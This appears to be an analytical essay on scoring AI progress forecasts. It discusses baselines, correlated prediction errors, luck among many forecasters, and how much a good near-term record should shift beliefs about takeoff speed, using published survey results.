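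Some of the evidence in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) comes from forecasts whose target dates haven't arrived, so the only errors that can be seen yet are underestimates of progress. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem as important as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have done so in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. If the result holds up, the median forecast was about 28 years too late. But if a milestone that researchers expected in 2030 takes until 2050, that forecast can't be counted as wrong yet.

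Fixed deadlines create a similar asymmetry. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts surveyed in April and May 2026 gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed. When a trend is rising, graders can learn that a forecast was too low months before its deadline, but they can't learn that one was too high until the deadline arrives. A tally made in October will therefore overstate the share of forecasts that were too low.

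Even so, the misses were too large for this to explain them all. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but it had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July.

Todd says that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend of the previous year would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. That was reasonable at the time, but anyone who had based their forecasts entirely on the fast trend would now have a better score.

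### Comparing forecasters with a baseline

A score means little without something to compare it to. Skill relative to a baseline forecast is

1 − (forecaster's average score / baseline's average score)

so a perfect forecaster gets 1, one who merely matches the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number. The simplest baseline is that nothing changes.

For the AI 2025 survey, the AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, and Epoch AI analyzed the results. In the table, each forecast's score is its distance from the outcome, and the starting values include OpenAI's o3 where such values were available.

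| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill against no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
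| AI companies' annualized revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −6.9 |

The median forecaster did well on benchmarks, predicted only about half the actual revenue, and did far worse on public concern than a forecast of no change would have. The revenue comparison is a little unfair to the forecasters, because the survey gave them an outdated starting value. Epoch AI puts the correct value at about $6.4 billion, but tripling that would have produced a forecast of $19.2 billion, still much too low.

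OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so the survey also recorded how people reacted to a release. The best score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Epoch AI calls this slight overupdating, and its own analyst admitted to overupdating more. But the later median was still about three times as close to the result as the earlier one, so ignoring o3 would have been worse.

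In a field that moves as fast as AI, a forecast of no change is an easier baseline to beat than one that extends the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individuals in the 2022 tournament beat neither across 38 resolved questions. Many of the questions favored the baselines because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change baseline, but no evidence that it beat the trend.

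A baseline also shows when a forecaster deserves neither credit nor blame. In a post for Planned Obsolescence at the start of 2026, Cotra forecast that the top ECI score would be 169 by the end of the year. The record was then 154 and rising by 15.5 points a year, so her forecast almost exactly matched the trend. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, about five points above both her forecast and the trend, so her skill relative to the trend was roughly zero.

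Forecasting records without probabilities are harder to judge. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% hit rate could be impressive or poor, depending on how likely the predictions seemed at the time.

### Correlated predictions

Forecasts about AI tend to be right or wrong together, because they depend on the same underlying rate of progress. If n predictions have errors with a correlation of ρ between every pair, their average is as precise as the average of

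n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent predictions. For the 15 graded predictions in *AI 2027*, a correlation of 0.5 gives 15/8, or about 1.9. Adding more predictions hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.

| Correlation between predictions | Independent predictions that 15 are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 |
| 0.25 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 |

Nobody has measured how correlated the predictions in *AI 2027* are, but its seven predictions about computing power are unlikely to be close to independent. Suppose the pace multipliers of individual predictions have a standard deviation of 0.4. The average of 15 independent multipliers would have a standard error of 0.10. If the correlation between them were 0.5, the standard error would be 0.29, so a measured pace of 0.75 could easily come from a true pace of 0.5 or 1. The difference between the February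 and August results is much smaller than this standard error.

The same correction applies to the 2022 tournament. On three AI benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios gives 65 to 1 in favor of the experts. But all four questions resolved the way they did because AI improved faster than people expected. With a correlation of 0.5, the four questions count as only 1.6 independent ones, and the combined ratio falls to roughly 5 to 1.

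Calibration figures have the same weakness. In the AI 2025 survey, some people also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 77% of these 906 ranges did, which is close to the target. But the ranges covered only seven outcomes, and the share containing the answer varied from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. With a few more questions like the one about revenue, the same people would have looked overconfident.

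### Luck among many forecasters

When enough people make forecasts, some will have perfect records by chance. If 100 people guess the answers to five even-odds questions, each has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, so about three of them will, and there is a 96% chance that at least one does. Reporters and readers then hear from those three, just as they hear about the highest-scoring models.

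The chance that a forecaster with a perfect record is skilled depends on how common skill is and how independent the questions are. Suppose 100 people answer five yes-or-no questions. Ten are skilled and have an 80% chance of getting each question right, while the other 90 guess and have a 50% chance. On average, 3.3 of the skilled forecasters and 2.8 of the guessers get all five right, so someone with a perfect record has a 54% chance of being skilled, up from 10% before the results were known. If all five answers depend on one thing, such as whether AI progress stays fast, an average of eight skilled forecasters and 45 guessers get perfect records, and the chance of skill is only 15%.

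The AI 2025 survey had four times as many participants as this example and only about a dozen questions. Cotra finished third, although by her own account she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and predicted revenue of about $17 billion when the actual figure was $30.5 billion. Her result is still some evidence of skill, since she did better than 418 people, many of whom made similar mistakes, but someone would have come third even if everyone had been guessing.

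A second year of forecasts is a better test because graders know in advance whom to watch. Besides her ECI forecast for the end of 2026, Cotra gave medians of 24 hours for the 50% time horizon and $110 billion for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. All three forecasts now look too low. The time horizon has reached about a working week, roughly her 80th percentile, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone had a combined annualized revenue of $100 billion by July. These misses are moderate, and together they should count as little more than one miss, because faster AI progress would have caused all three.

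### How much a good record should count

Trusting a forecaster about takeoff because they predicted benchmarks well assumes that skill at one carries over to the other. The best available evidence offers little support for this. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between accuracy on short-run questions and views about various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. In the AI 2025 survey, people who expected machines to do every human task better and more cheaply by 2030 scored about the same on benchmarks as people who expected it later. If the two groups predict benchmarks equally well, their accuracy on benchmarks can't show which is right about when machines will do every task.

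This doesn't prove that skill fails to carry over. The tournament measured whether accurate people hold different views, and nobody knows yet whose views about 2100 are right. The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel and plans to identify the most accurate members on AI questions and look at what else they believe (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*). The panel's members disagree enough to make this worthwhile. The quarter of superforecasters with the highest forecasts expected AI to score at least 60% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by 2030, well above the median forecast. According to Todd, AI had already reached 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2025.

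Misjudging the past pace of AI progress also explains only part of the disagreement about long-range dates. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert expected AI to outperform nearly all professionals at non-physical work in 2050, assuming it does so this century. If these experts underestimated the speed of progress by a factor of 1.5, correcting for that would move the date to about 2042, still more than a decade later than Kokotajlo's forecast. The rest of the gap comes from different views about what AI needs to learn and whether it can speed up its own development.

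This example shows how much a good record might reasonably change a belief about takeoff speed. Suppose one forecaster gives a fast takeoff a 60% chance and another gives it 20%. A reader who trusts them equally would say 40%. The first forecaster then does better on near-term AI questions, with a likelihood ratio of 5 after allowing for correlation, as in the tournament. If near-term accuracy carried over fully to takeoff forecasts, the reader should trust the first forecaster five times as much as the second and move to 53%. If there is only a 20% chance that it carries over, the effective ratio is about 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, and the reader should move to 46%.

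Six points is a modest change for what would be an unusually good record. A forecaster's success on one year's benchmarks warrants a smaller change, and so does a scenario that has unfolded at 75% of its predicted pace.

Forecasts about the speed of AI research would be a better test. In a pilot, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions. If one of those conditions is met, graders can score only the forecasts made for that condition.

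Suppose someone who expects a fast takeoff gives a 70% chance that overall AI progress will be at least three times its historical rate by the end of 2027, and a skeptic gives 15%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 4.7 in favor of the first person, and a reader who had trusted the two equally should now give the first person's view 82% of their trust. If it doesn't, the ratio is 2.8 in favor of the skeptic, and the first person's share should fall to 26%. This one result would help the reader judge between the two views of takeoff more than dozens of benchmark scores that both people had forecast almost identically.
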